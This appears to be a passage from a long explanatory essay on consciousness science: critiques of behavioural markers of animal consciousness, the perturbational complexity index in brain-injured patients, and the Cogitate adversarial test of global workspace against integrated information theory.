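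Michel calls the usual markers of consciousness "The List", which includes trace conditioning, planning, play, episodic memory and recognising oneself in a mirror. Some were added without any experiment, based on intuitions such as that no animal would give itself painkillers unless it felt pain. Michel distrusts these intuitions because people notice only what they do consciously. Someone who considers a hamburger on a menu and rejects it notices their self-control, but they would have noticed nothing if an unconscious process had kept the hamburger from coming to mind.

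Even when a conscious state helps with a task, it may not help because it is conscious. Most people feel that they remember the tilt of a pattern by picturing it, but people with aphantasia, who report no mental imagery, remember it just as well. Michel allows that the markers may be related to consciousness, but he thinks that intuition gives no good reason to believe they require it and that experiments are needed.

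### Weak signals and hard tasks

His criticism of the experiments is about signal strength, which is how discriminable a stimulus is to the perceiver. This differs from the stimulus's physical intensity. When a short-sighted person takes off their glasses, the letters on a page stay the same but become harder to tell apart. Distraction can have a similar effect. Michel's argument goes roughly as follows:

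1. To make a stimulus unconscious, researchers usually mask it, dim it, or show something more striking to the other eye.
2. These methods also make the stimulus much harder to discriminate.
3. Harder tasks need stronger signals.
4. So people may fail a hard task in the unconscious condition because the signal is too weak, whether or not the task requires consciousness.

Michel illustrates the third step by comparing himself with an Olympic weightlifter. Both could lift 20 grams equally well, and the difference between them would appear only with heavy weights.

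Suppose people can tell a square from a diamond 98% of the time when they see it clearly and 64% of the time when a mask keeps them from seeing it consciously. In a task that needs one correct identification, they still do better than guessing with the masked shapes. In a task that needs five in a row, success falls to 90% for the clear shapes and 11% for the masked ones. A researcher might conclude that the second task requires consciousness, although the gap in this example comes only from how well people can tell the shapes apart.

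### Two kinds of learning

In the blinking experiments, the tone and the puff of air overlap in delay conditioning and are separated by a gap in trace conditioning. Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, cite Clark and Squire, among others, for the view that trace conditioning requires consciousness.

Michel cites several results that don't fit this. People told about the connection still failed to learn across the gap when distracted. Distractions during the gap also reduced trace conditioning in mice. Other studies have found trace conditioning during quiet non-REM sleep and even under anaesthesia. Michel's explanation is that distraction weakens the signal from the tone, leaving it strong enough for delay conditioning but not for trace conditioning, which is harder.

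This explanation is less direct than the one for masked pictures. People in the original experiments could hear the tone, but many couldn't report its connection with the puff. Michel must therefore also claim that distraction made the tone significantly harder to discriminate, which researchers could test by measuring how well distracted people discriminate it. The results from sleep and anaesthesia do not depend on that claim. If they hold up, and the subjects were not experiencing the tones, at least some trace conditioning happens without consciousness.

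Instrumental learning is learning which actions bring rewards. Skora and colleagues found no instrumental learning from masked or suppressed stimuli in people, and concluded that such learning requires consciousness. But other researchers have found it in headless cockroaches and in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain. A severed spinal cord may be learning something much simpler, though, than what Skora and colleagues asked people to learn.

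Monkeys with blindsight are a closer comparison. According to *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys*, monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex can locate stimuli, but behave as if unaware of them when they have to report whether anything appeared. Kato and colleagues had such monkeys search with their eyes for a hidden area of a screen. When they found it, a cue appeared in the blind part of their visual field. The monkeys learned where to look, but kept searching after finding the area, apparently unaware that the cue had appeared.

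Michel thinks the results differ because masking leaves almost no usable signal, while blindsight leaves a fairly strong one. This would explain both sets of results, but it assumes that the monkeys' behaviour shows what they were unconscious of. Crump and Birch note that a sceptic would not accept a monkey's response on a yes-or-no task as a report of experience, since unconscious information might guide that response too.

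### Keeping the signal strong

Michel accepts two ways of separating consciousness from signal strength. One is to match performance, so that people discriminate the stimuli equally well in the conscious and unconscious conditions. If they still fail at another task in the unconscious condition, a weak signal can't be the reason. His main example is the blindsight patient GY. Even when GY performed equally well in the damaged and normal parts of his visual field, his bets were a poorer guide to his accuracy in the damaged part. This suggests that judging one's own accuracy, which psychologists call metacognition, may be linked to consciousness.

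The other way is to find a task on which a stronger signal makes unconscious performance worse. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to say where a stimulus had *not* appeared. In the damaged part of his visual field he did worse than chance, so he tended to choose the place where the stimulus was. He did even worse when they increased the stimulus's contrast. If his only problem had been a weak signal, more contrast should have helped. Michel takes this as evidence that people need consciousness to override an automatic response and follow a new rule.

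Both results come from one man with brain damage, which may have affected more than his consciousness. For example, it might have spared the pathways that draw attention to a stimulus but cut off those that apply a rule to it. More contrast would then make his errors worse even if the pathways that apply the rule had nothing to do with experience. The results also can't persuade anyone who agrees with Phillips that GY had degraded conscious vision. But performance can sometimes be matched without such unusual patients. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found conditions in which healthy people identified stimuli equally well but said they had seen them more often in one condition than in another.

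### The monkeys and the star

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, looked for opposite effects of conscious and nonconscious perception in animals. They tested four monkeys and 145 people. A star appeared on one side of a screen just before a target appeared on the other. Anyone who worked out this rule could use the star to find the target faster. The star lasted 250 milliseconds, long enough for people to see it, or 17 or 33 milliseconds, after which people generally said they had seen nothing.

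After the long star, both people and monkeys learned to look to the opposite side. After the brief one, both were slower to find the target than when the cues gave no information, apparently because the star drew their attention to the wrong side. In *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, Ben-Haim and colleagues describe a similar result from a task in which the star marked one of two treasure chests and the reward was in the other. With brief stars, the monkeys chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. The researchers concluded that monkeys, like people, have both conscious and unconscious vision.

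Michel objects that a star shown for 250 milliseconds is also a much stronger signal than one shown for 33. A very weak signal may attract attention but not be enough for learning a rule. The experimenters had anticipated this and told some of the human participants about the brief stars partway through. Many then reported seeing them and did nearly as well as with long ones. Crump and Birch, in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, consider this good evidence that awareness made the difference, because telling people about the stars did not strengthen the signal. Michel thinks it probably did, by making people more vigilant. He is right that the signal could change even though the star did not, but nobody can tell how much it changed without measuring how well people could discriminate the star before and after they were told.

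In another version, people knew the rule from the start, but they still did better than chance when they said they had seen the star and worse when they said they hadn't. This rules out the idea that a weak signal only prevents learning, but a weak signal could also be insufficient for applying a rule one already knows.

Michel says that a better experiment would strengthen the brief star while keeping it unconscious, and show that performance got worse, as GY's did. This is harder with monkeys, because experimenters would need a way to know the star had stayed unconscious. Crump and Birch propose varying the duration gradually and looking for a sudden change in performance. If it came at about 50 milliseconds, for example, they would look for the same threshold in other tasks, such as trace conditioning and metacognition. Michel's rule that harder tasks need stronger signals suggests that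 the threshold should move as tasks get harder if no special conscious process is involved. A threshold shared by easy and hard tasks would therefore be hard to explain by signal strength alone. Crump and Birch think such a result would be convincing even for bees or octopuses, where researchers can't rely on a resemblance to human brains.

Others think the experiment has a deeper problem. In *Animal consciousness*, Hampton wants a theory of what consciousness does before anyone infers it from behaviour. People can learn grammars and complex motor skills unconsciously, so it is odd that they should need consciousness to look away from a star. In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, Gutfreund (2024) argues that the monkeys could have learned the rule without being aware of anything, and that using human reports to interpret their behaviour assumes what the experiment was supposed to show.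 Gutfreund thinks no experiment could solve this problem. That standard would also rule out Crump and Birch's shared threshold. It seems too strict if evidence can make consciousness more likely without proving it.

### Bone length and height

Schwitzgebel thinks highly of Michel's paper but disputes its central claim, that signal strength is a confound. A confound is a separate factor that varies with the one under study and might explain its apparent effects. Researchers deal with confounds by holding them constant. But if the factor is part of what they are studying, this removes some of the effect they are looking for, a problem Schwitzgebel calls overcontrol.

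Suppose someone wants to know whether height helps in basketball. It would be absurd to compare only people with equally long bones, because long bones are most of what makes people tall. Michel replies that consciousness and signal strength can't be the same thing, because one can differ without the other, as in blindsight. Schwitzgebel points out that height can also differ without bone length. People are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night, because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. A researcher could therefore hold bone length constant by comparing the same players at both times. If each centimetre added 0.2 points a game, players 20 centimetres apart would differ by four points, but the morning advantage would be at most 0.4. The researcher might easily miss it and conclude that height doesn't matter.

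Michel answers that consciousness and signal strength can diverge widely. Some blindsight patients get 80–90% of answers right while denying that they see anything, and one patient, DB, was sometimes more accurate where he reported no awareness than where he reported some. When people have to spot two targets in a rapid stream, their accuracy on the second can change sharply with the gap between the targets while its reported visibility stays the same. Michel also cites evidence that when neurons are more excitable before a stimulus, people report greater visibility and confidence but do not discriminate any better. This finding is weaker evidence because false alarms also rise, so people may just have become readier to say "yes".

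Large dissociations make it less likely that consciousness is almost entirely signal strength. Signal strength may still be part of consciousness, as suggested by global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting. If broadcasting helps with discriminating a stimulus, then matching discrimination performance across conditions removes part of what consciousness does.

Michel replies that broadcasting can't be necessary for discrimination, since people can discriminate some stimuli unconsciously. He argues that it improves discrimination at most, and that differences that arise before broadcasting would still be a confound. He accepts that if broadcasting does improve discrimination, requiring exact matching would be too strict.

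The choice of control therefore depends on the theory. Suppose a conscious picture produces a signal with a *d*′ of 2 in the visual system, and broadcasting raises the person's final sensitivity to 2.5. A fair unconscious comparison would also start with a signal of 2. An experimenter who matched final performance would have to use an unconscious picture with a signal of 2.5, which gives the unconscious condition an advantage. If broadcasting adds nothing, matching performance is fair. The experimenter can't tell from performance alone whether broadcasting adds anything.

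This matters most when an experiment finds no difference. If a person does equally well in both conditions, consciousness may be unnecessary for the task, or the stronger unconscious signal may have made up for its absence. Schwitzgebel argues that it would be circular to use such results against global workspace theory, because researchers can trust the method to avoid overcontrol only if that theory is false. A difference that remains after matching, such as the one in GY's bets, is more secure because an unfair advantage for the unconscious condition should have made it smaller.

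Michel and Schwitzgebel agree on more than this dispute suggests. Michel says his criticism of the animal studies needs only the weaker claim that the unconscious condition should include some useful unconscious vision. Nobody would test what consciousness does by having people close their eyes on half the trials or wear glasses that blurred everything. Schwitzgebel accepts almost all of this. Michel adds that anyone who considers closed eyes and blurring glasses obvious confounds, but not masking, needs a principled way to distinguish them. Global workspace theory could provide one by separating what happens before broadcasting from what happens after it, but only for people who already accept the theory.

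### Evidence without a verdict

In the abstract of a talk on the same argument, Michel (2025) says that until researchers do better experiments, finding these markers in animals "should not convince the skeptics one bit". Grilo (2026), whose summary of the paper Michel approved, agreed with a reader that the argument is stronger against the claim that a marker requires consciousness than against the claim that it modestly raises the probability of consciousness.

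A marker raises the probability that a species is conscious as long as it is more common in conscious species than in unconscious ones. Suppose someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that fish are conscious learns that they can do trace conditioning. If 90% of conscious species and 30% of unconscious species can do it, the probability rises to 43%. If 90% of conscious species and 80% of unconscious species can do it, the probability rises only to 22%. Evidence of trace conditioning under anaesthesia is a reason to prefer a figure closer to 22%. "Not one bit" would be correct only if the marker were equally common in both groups, and Michel's argument doesn't show that. But a sceptic can still say that nobody has given a good reason to think the marker is more common in conscious species.

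Adding more markers helps less if they all measure the same ability. Five independent markers, each 1.5 times as common in conscious animals as in others, would raise the probability that an animal is conscious from 20% to about 65%. If all five show that the animal is good at using strong signals, they are closer to a single marker, which would raise the probability to about 27%.

According to *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* (Daniel, 2026), Michel is prepared to attribute consciousness to mammals, which have a cortex, and to birds, which have a functional equivalent, but not to fish or insects. However, evidence from brains can have the same problem as evidence from behaviour. In a 2026 paper described in *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?* (Neuroscience News), Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Hakwan Lau and colleagues argue that many experiments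 used to support theories of consciousness may only reveal how the brain processes information in general.

Brain evidence in animals may also depend on the disputed behavioural markers. In 2020 Nieder and colleagues trained two crows to respond according to whether a faint grey square had appeared. After a 2.5-second delay, a coloured cue showed the birds which response meant "yes". The activity of some neurons tracked whether the crows went on to indicate that they had seen a square, rather than how bright it was, and the researchers took this activity as a marker of consciousness in birds. As Crump and Birch point out, this assumes that the crows' responses were reports of experience. One reason to think they were is that people seem to connect events across such a delay only when they are conscious of them, but much of the evidence for that comes from trace conditioning, one of the disputed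 markers.

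## A brain index tested on unresponsive patients

Unlike the crows, which had learned a way to answer, some people with severe brain injuries wake and sleep but can't answer at all. If such a patient shows no sign of awareness, doctors diagnose a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness. If the patient shows definite but inconsistent signs, such as sometimes following an object with their eyes, doctors diagnose a minimally conscious state. These diagnoses depend on patients' ability to hear, understand and move, so a conscious patient who has lost those abilities may look like an unconscious one.

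The perturbational complexity index doesn't require the patient to do anything. Researchers stimulate the brain, record its response and calculate a single number. They have also checked the index against people's reports in clear cases, much as people once checked thermoscopes against touch, so it is a good candidate to do for consciousness what thermoscopes did for temperature.

### From a magnetic pulse to a number

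Researchers hold a coil against the head and send a strong current through it for a few hundred microseconds. The current's changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the brain, which makes neurons fire. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field from a typical coil falls to half its strength within 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres of the brain's surface, so the pulse mainly affects the cortex just under the coil. About 60 electrodes on the scalp then record how the activity spreads.

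Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned such recordings into an index in four steps:

1. They averaged the responses to many pulses, typically 150 or more, to cancel out activity unrelated to the pulse.
2. They estimated where in the cortex the activity came from. For each location and moment in the first 300 milliseconds, they wrote 1 if the pulse had caused significant activity and 0 if it hadn't.
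3. They measured how far they could compress this grid of digits, as a computer compresses a file.
4. They divided the result by the value expected for a random grid with the same proportion of 1s, to allow for differences in the amount of activity.

A toy example with four locations and six moments shows what the third step measures:

| Location | Local response | Uniform response | Varied response |
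|---|---|---|---|
| A | 011100 | 011100 | 011000 |
| B | 000000 | 011100 | 110101 |
| C | 000000 | 011100 | 001110 |
| D | 000000 | 011100 | 100010 |

To compress a response, we join its four rows into one string of 24 digits. Reading from the left, we cut off a chunk as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. The local response gives four chunks: 0, 1, 110 and a long run of zeros. The uniform response gives five: 0, 1, 110, 001 and the remaining digits, which only repeat what came before. The varied response gives nine: 0, 1, 10, 001, 101, 0100, 111, 01000 and 10. The varied response contains slightly fewer 1s than the uniform one, so its higher count does not come from more activity.

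The index should therefore be low if activity stays near the coil, or if it spreads widely but every area responds in the same way. It should be high only if many areas respond differently from one another. Casali and colleagues illustrate this with one volunteer, who scored 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief local response and a much stronger pulse set off a wave across the cortex, but the index was just above 0.2 both times.

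Random noise is also hard to compress, which is one reason to stimulate the brain instead of only recording its activity. Averaging the responses removes most of the noise unrelated to the pulse. Researchers would still like to do without the coil, and *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) explores ways to measure complexity in recordings made without a pulse.

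### Setting the cutoff

Casali and colleagues first measured 32 healthy people. When awake, they scored between 0.44 and 0.67, and the location of the pulse, its strength and whether their eyes were open made no significant difference. In deep sleep or under one of three anaesthetics, scores were between 0.12 and 0.31. The anaesthetics work in different ways, so a side effect of one drug is unlikely to explain the drop. One person scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

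*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) then tested a benchmark group of 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index* (Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) describes the group in more detail. The conscious recordings came from healthy people and brain-injured patients who were awake and able to communicate, and from healthy people who were dreaming or had taken the anaesthetic ketamine. The dreamers and the people on ketamine did not respond during the recording but described experiences afterwards. The unconscious recordings came from healthy people in deep sleep or under other anaesthetics who reported no experiences on waking.

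The researchers compared how well different cutoffs separated the two sets of recordings, and 0.31 separated them without error. They chose that cutoff to fit these recordings, so the result is weaker evidence than a perfect score on new people would be. The best evidence comes from the dreamers and the people on ketamine, because an index that only measured responsiveness would have classed them as unconscious.

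The comparison with the thermoscope works well up to this point, but the index may not be able to correct the reports it is based on. A person who had an experience under anaesthesia and forgot it would count as unconscious in the benchmark, like the driver who remembers nothing of the road. This could well happen with midazolam, one of the anaesthetics, because it impairs memory. If such experiences were common, the cutoff might separate experiences that people can later remember from everything else. People could correct touch because the same water felt different to each hand, but when someone wakes up with nothing to report, there is no similar contradiction to reveal a forgotten experience.

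The benchmark also tested only whether or not people were conscious. Healthy, awake people can differ by 0.2 on the index, which is no reason to think the higher scorers are more conscious. Some results do suggest that the index tracks degrees of consciousness. Six people under light propofol sedation scored between 0.34 and 0.42, lower than when awake and higher than when fully anaesthetised. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Parietal rTMS Induced Changes in Cortical Excitability*, found that a faster version of the index correlated strongly (0.82) with bedside scores in ten minimally conscious patients. But bedside scores mostly reflect what patients can do, which may not match how conscious they are.

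### Results in patients

Casali and colleagues also tested 20 patients with brain injuries. The six in a vegetative state scored between 0.19 and 0.31, and the six in a minimally conscious state scored between 0.32 and 0.49. Six more had recovered enough to communicate and scored between 0.37 and 0.52. The remaining two, who had locked-in syndrome, were fully conscious but could communicate only by moving their eyes. They scored between 0.51 and 0.62, about the same as healthy people. The groups are in the order one would hope for, but the highest vegetative score was only 0.01 below the lowest minimally conscious score.

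In 2016, Casarotto and colleagues tested larger groups and found scores above the cutoff in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) and 9 of 43 vegetative patients. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow with help from two members of the Milan group. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) reports that 92.3% of their minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff. In the 2024 study, all 39 minimally conscious patients did, including some whose ordinary EEG looked more like that of vegetative patients. However, 28 of the 40 patients originally recruited for that study had already taken part in the 2016 one.

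Researchers usually stimulate several places in a patient's brain and keep the highest score. In healthy people the score hardly depends on the place, but a pulse to damaged cortex may produce no response. Regnault rejected mercury thermometers for high temperatures because two of them in the same place disagreed. Keeping the highest score is more defensible than ignoring such a disagreement, because damage at the stimulated place is a specific reason to distrust the lower score. But keeping the highest score also gives a patient several chances to exceed the cutoff.

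### Asking patients to imagine tennis

Other tests look for signs that an unresponsive patient is following instructions. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her home. The two instructions increased blood flow in different parts of her brain, much as they did in healthy volunteers, according to the narrative review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*.

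*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 patients at six centres. Each patient had a brain scan, an EEG or both while hearing instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in at least one test. Just over half of these 60 showed some other sign of consciousness at the bedside, such as following things with their eyes. Going by the published percentages, about 28 of roughly 140 patients (one in five) in a coma or vegetative state responded.

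The tests also missed many patients. Among the 112 who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed. The researchers had set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false alarms, and the tasks required people to understand an instruction, remember it and concentrate for minutes. Even healthy volunteers did not always pass. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

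A positive result on a command test is more persuasive than a high score on the index, because it is hard to see how someone could keep imagining tennis on request without being conscious. The command tests are close to ordinary reports, except that the patient answers with brain activity instead of speech. A high index score is less direct evidence. Casarotto and colleagues describe it as a sign that a patient may keep a "capacity for consciousness", and it doesn't show what the patient is experiencing. But the index seems to miss far fewer patients than the command tests do, although the percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies tested different people.

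### Checking the index without reports

The nine vegetative patients with high scores might have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index might have been wrong about them. If none of the 43 patients was conscious, the false alarm rate was 21%, compared with zero in the benchmark. Such a large difference would be surprising, but the benchmark can't rule it out because all of its unconscious people had healthy brains, although some of its conscious people had brain injuries. Some damaged brains may respond in irregular, hard-to-compress ways even when the patient has no experience. Testing this directly would require brain-injured patients already known to be unconscious.

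A recent case shows the same difficulty. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of the method on a patient in the acute stage of a brain injury. Behavioural tests, scans and EEG tasks had suggested a vegetative state, but the complexity of the brain's response pointed towards consciousness. The case shows that the method is practical in intensive care, but not which result was right.

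BiotechHunter's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness* lists a larger trial in which researchers plan to test 120 intensive care patients by 2029. They will classify each patient by the highest level of consciousness found in repeated bedside examinations, task-based EEG and task-based brain scans, and then judge the index against this classification. If a conscious patient fails all of those tests but scores high on the index, the high score will count as a false alarm. This could happen often, because command tests missed most of the patients who could visibly follow commands. The trial could therefore underestimate the index's accuracy in the patients for whom doctors would most want to use it.

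The trial will also test whether the index predicts recovery, which doctors can check later without relying on any of these tests. Accurate predictions would be useful and would make the high scores more credible. But a brain might respond in a complex way because it is about to recover consciousness, even if it hasn't yet.

Another check, used in thermometry, is whether different methods agree. Pouillet could trust his figure for the freezing point of mercury because different kinds of thermometer gave nearly the same answer. In the multicentre study, brain scans and EEG agreed hardly better than chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the two methods may measure different things, or that patients' alertness may have changed between tests. Unlike the temperature of mercury at its freezing point, a patient's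 condition can change within hours.

Casali and colleagues recommended testing the index on vegetative patients who consistently respond to instructions in a scanner. If nearly all of them scored high, this would be strong evidence that the index detects consciousness in injured brains, because the two methods have little in common. But it would not show how many unconscious patients also score high. Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues (2025), in *Covert consciousness*, estimate that up to a quarter of behaviourally unresponsive patients show high complexity, highly varied EEG responses or brain activity that changes on command. They note that researchers have treated each of these as evidence of consciousness only "to varying degrees". Another 2025 paper, also titled *Covert Consciousness*, calls for systematic validation and minimum reporting standards for such tests.

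### A marker need not be what consciousness is

Unlike the makers of the first thermoscopes, the researchers who devised the index began with a theoretical idea of what they were measuring. They drew it from the thinking behind integrated information theory, which one of them, Giulio Tononi, originated. They reasoned that if every experience is both unified and specific, a conscious brain should have parts that influence one another but behave differently.

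However, the index is not Φ, the theory's own measure. Calculating Φ exactly for a real brain is far from feasible because computing time grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts. Researchers have to use approximations, which can disagree with each other. A high index therefore doesn't show that a brain has a high Φ.

Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, distinguish three claims that people often run together:

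- A marker of consciousness is any evidence that someone is conscious.
- A neural correlate is the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a particular experience.
- A constituent is what consciousness is, in the way that water is H₂O.

Michel and Lau accept that measures related to integrated information can be good markers of consciousness, and call this view "Empirical IIT". "Fundamental IIT" is the much stronger claim that consciousness is identical with integrated information. Evidence for Empirical IIT may fit other theories equally well. For example, a complex network may be the best way to achieve the broadcasting that global workspace theory requires. A doctor can therefore use the index without accepting integrated information theory, and the index's success is only weak evidence for it.

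*Covert Brain Complexity in the Intensive Care Unit* called the index "a neural correlate of consciousness" in its preprint and "an emerging indicator of consciousness" in its published abstract. The second description is closer to what the evidence supports, because a single number for the whole brain does not identify the events responsible for any particular experience.

Michel and Lau also point out that awake people can think, remember and plan much better than unconscious people. The index might reflect these abilities instead of experience itself. In *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026) used a version of the index with people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, who are plainly conscious. Neuroscience News reports that the patients' brain responses were less complex than those of healthy older people.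 Hagan and colleagues describe attention, memory and planning as conscious processes, so they can take the lower scores as a sign that the disease affects consciousness. But if consciousness means subjective experience, it is not obvious that memory loss reduces it. The result fits at least as well with the idea that the index partly reflects cognitive ability.

Michel and Lau do not see this as an objection to using the index as a marker, since a marker only has to correlate with consciousness, for whatever reason. That is reasonable for people like those in the benchmark, in whom researchers have checked the correlation, but less so for patients with severe injuries, because whether the correlation still holds may depend on why it exists. If the index works by detecting the brain's capacity for thought, a patient who had lost most of that capacity but could still feel pain might score below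 0.31. A low score would then be weak evidence that the patient felt nothing.

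## Testing rival theories against each other

A doctor can use the perturbational complexity index without knowing which theory of consciousness is true, but under the theory-first strategy, researchers have to find out which theory is true before they can judge whether a newborn or an octopus is conscious. Until recently, researchers seldom compared theories directly. Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021) surveyed publications in the field in *Comparing theories of consciousness* and found that most focused on a single theory.

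### Methods that predict conclusions

In 2022 Itay Yaron, Liad Mudrik and colleagues analysed 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in terms of global workspace theory, higher-order theories, recurrent processing theory or integrated information theory. (These are the same 412 experiments that located correlates of consciousness in almost every part of the cortex.) They recorded each experiment's methods, such as whether it compared seen with unseen stimuli or waking with sleep, and whether participants had to report what they saw. A computer program given only these choices correctly predicted about 80% of the time which theory an experiment would support. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* adds that in most of the studies, researchers interpreted the findings afterwards instead of testing a prediction made in advance.

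Mudrik and colleagues suggest that this may have biased the literature towards confirming theories. It could happen without dishonesty. If people press a button whenever they see something, the decision and the button press will activate their frontal cortex, which looks like support for global workspace theory. Comparing waking with deep sleep reveals changes in interactions across the whole cortex, which looks like support for integrated information theory. Both results could be correct, but the number of experiments supporting each theory would mostly reflect how many laboratories preferred each method.

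### The Cogitate experiment

An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this. Supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment for which they predict different results, and write down beforehand which results would count against each theory. People who favour neither theory then collect and analyse the data. The New York Times (2025) reports that Lucia Melloni and others began planning one in 2018 to test global workspace theory against integrated information theory. Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, who developed the two theories, put their names to the plan that Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

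The group, the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scanned 120 of the 256 participants with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the magnetic fields from the brains of another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which give the most precise timing and location of brain activity.

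All participants watched faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and looked out for two targets. In each block the targets were of two different kinds, such as a face and an object, so the other two kinds, which made up half of the pictures, were irrelevant to the task. The pictures' orientation and duration were always irrelevant. All the pictures were easy to see, and in a separate experiment with a surprise memory test, the consortium confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant ones too.

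The two camps made opposing predictions about where the brain represents what a person sees, how long the activity lasts, and which areas work together:

| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Content is clearest at the back of the cortex. **Found.** | Content is present in the prefrontal cortex. **Found for categories such as faces, but not for identity and barely for orientation.** |
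| Duration | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. **Found for category, but not for orientation.** | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears. **Found only when it appears.** |
| Connections | Areas at the back stay synchronised while the picture is visible. **Not found.** | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with visual areas. **Not found with the agreed measure, but found with an exploratory one.** |

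To test the first prediction, the researchers trained a program to use the recordings to identify what a person was looking at. With electrodes at the back of the cortex, it distinguished faces from objects more than 95% of the time. With prefrontal electrodes, it was right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Activity at the back was also enough to identify which way a face was turned, but the prefrontal electrode recordings and scans were not. With magnetic recordings of the prefrontal cortex, accuracy on this task was 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and even that difference may have come from signal leaking from further back. Adding prefrontal recordings to those from the back never improved the program's accuracy. This fits integrated information theory, but it also fits global workspace theory, which holds that the workspace passes information along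 without adding to it.

The most serious failure for global workspace theory was the missing response when a picture disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Weak recordings can't easily explain this, because 123 of the electrodes responded when the pictures appeared, and the same analysis found ten electrodes in visual areas that responded to both events.

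Integrated information theory did worst on synchrony. On the agreed measure, synchrony at the back of the cortex appeared only at low frequencies and for less than 0.75 seconds, whereas the theory's supporters had predicted synchrony in fast rhythms for as long as the picture was shown. This evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

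The consortium declined to name a winner. It also acknowledged that an experiment in which people see every picture may measure how the brain processes pictures rather than how it produces experience. Failed predictions are therefore more informative than successful ones. If a theory predicts that a certain brain event always accompanies an experience, and people have the experience without the event, that is evidence against the theory. Finding the event is weaker evidence for the theory, because the event might also have occurred without any experience.

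### What the two camps replied

Supporters of integrated information theory say the results confirm their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. But the participants' prefrontal cortices were working normally throughout, so the experiment can't show what they would have experienced without them.

They offer several explanations for the missing synchrony: there were too few electrodes in the right place, it may occur at lower frequencies, or small eye movements may have disrupted it. Lower frequencies would not make the prediction correct, because synchrony there also faded before the longer pictures disappeared. The eye movements are a better explanation. They became more common about half a second after a picture appeared, and each one shifts the image onto different neurons in early visual cortex. If so, synchrony should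 last longer when the image stays on the same part of the retina, which researchers could test. The consortium has also released its data, including the recordings that *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes, so outsiders can look for such effects.

Supporters of global workspace theory have also published their own reading of the results, as Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) note in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. They could argue that the workspace is larger than the prefrontal cortex. In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues recorded, Dehaene called equating the two a common error, because the parietal cortex also contains workspace neurons. But he also said that the prefrontal cortex and related areas should both represent any conscious content, even a fine visual detail if the person attends to it. The direction a face is pointing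 seems to be such a detail. He would have to say that too few prefrontal neurons represent it for these methods to detect.

They could also say that people did not consciously register the pictures disappearing, since nothing in the task depended on it. This would explain the missing response, but they would have to accept that people can stare at a picture in the middle of an empty screen and not experience it vanishing.

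When the consortium first presented its results in New York in 2023, the speakers quoted Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who had championed adversarial collaboration, as saying that "no one changes their mind". Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, report that both camps questioned the methods and interpretation mainly where the results went against them. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues also doubt that the approach can cover the field, because each project takes years, is expensive and compares only a few of the more than two dozen theories.

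Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that such tests are also limited because rival theories often make the same prediction. Recurrent processing theory also places visual experience at the back of the brain, and some higher-order theories also attribute its content to the prefrontal cortex. A test of such a prediction counts for or against every theory that makes it. To tell those theories apart, researchers need measurements for which the theories predict different results.

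### The other collaborations

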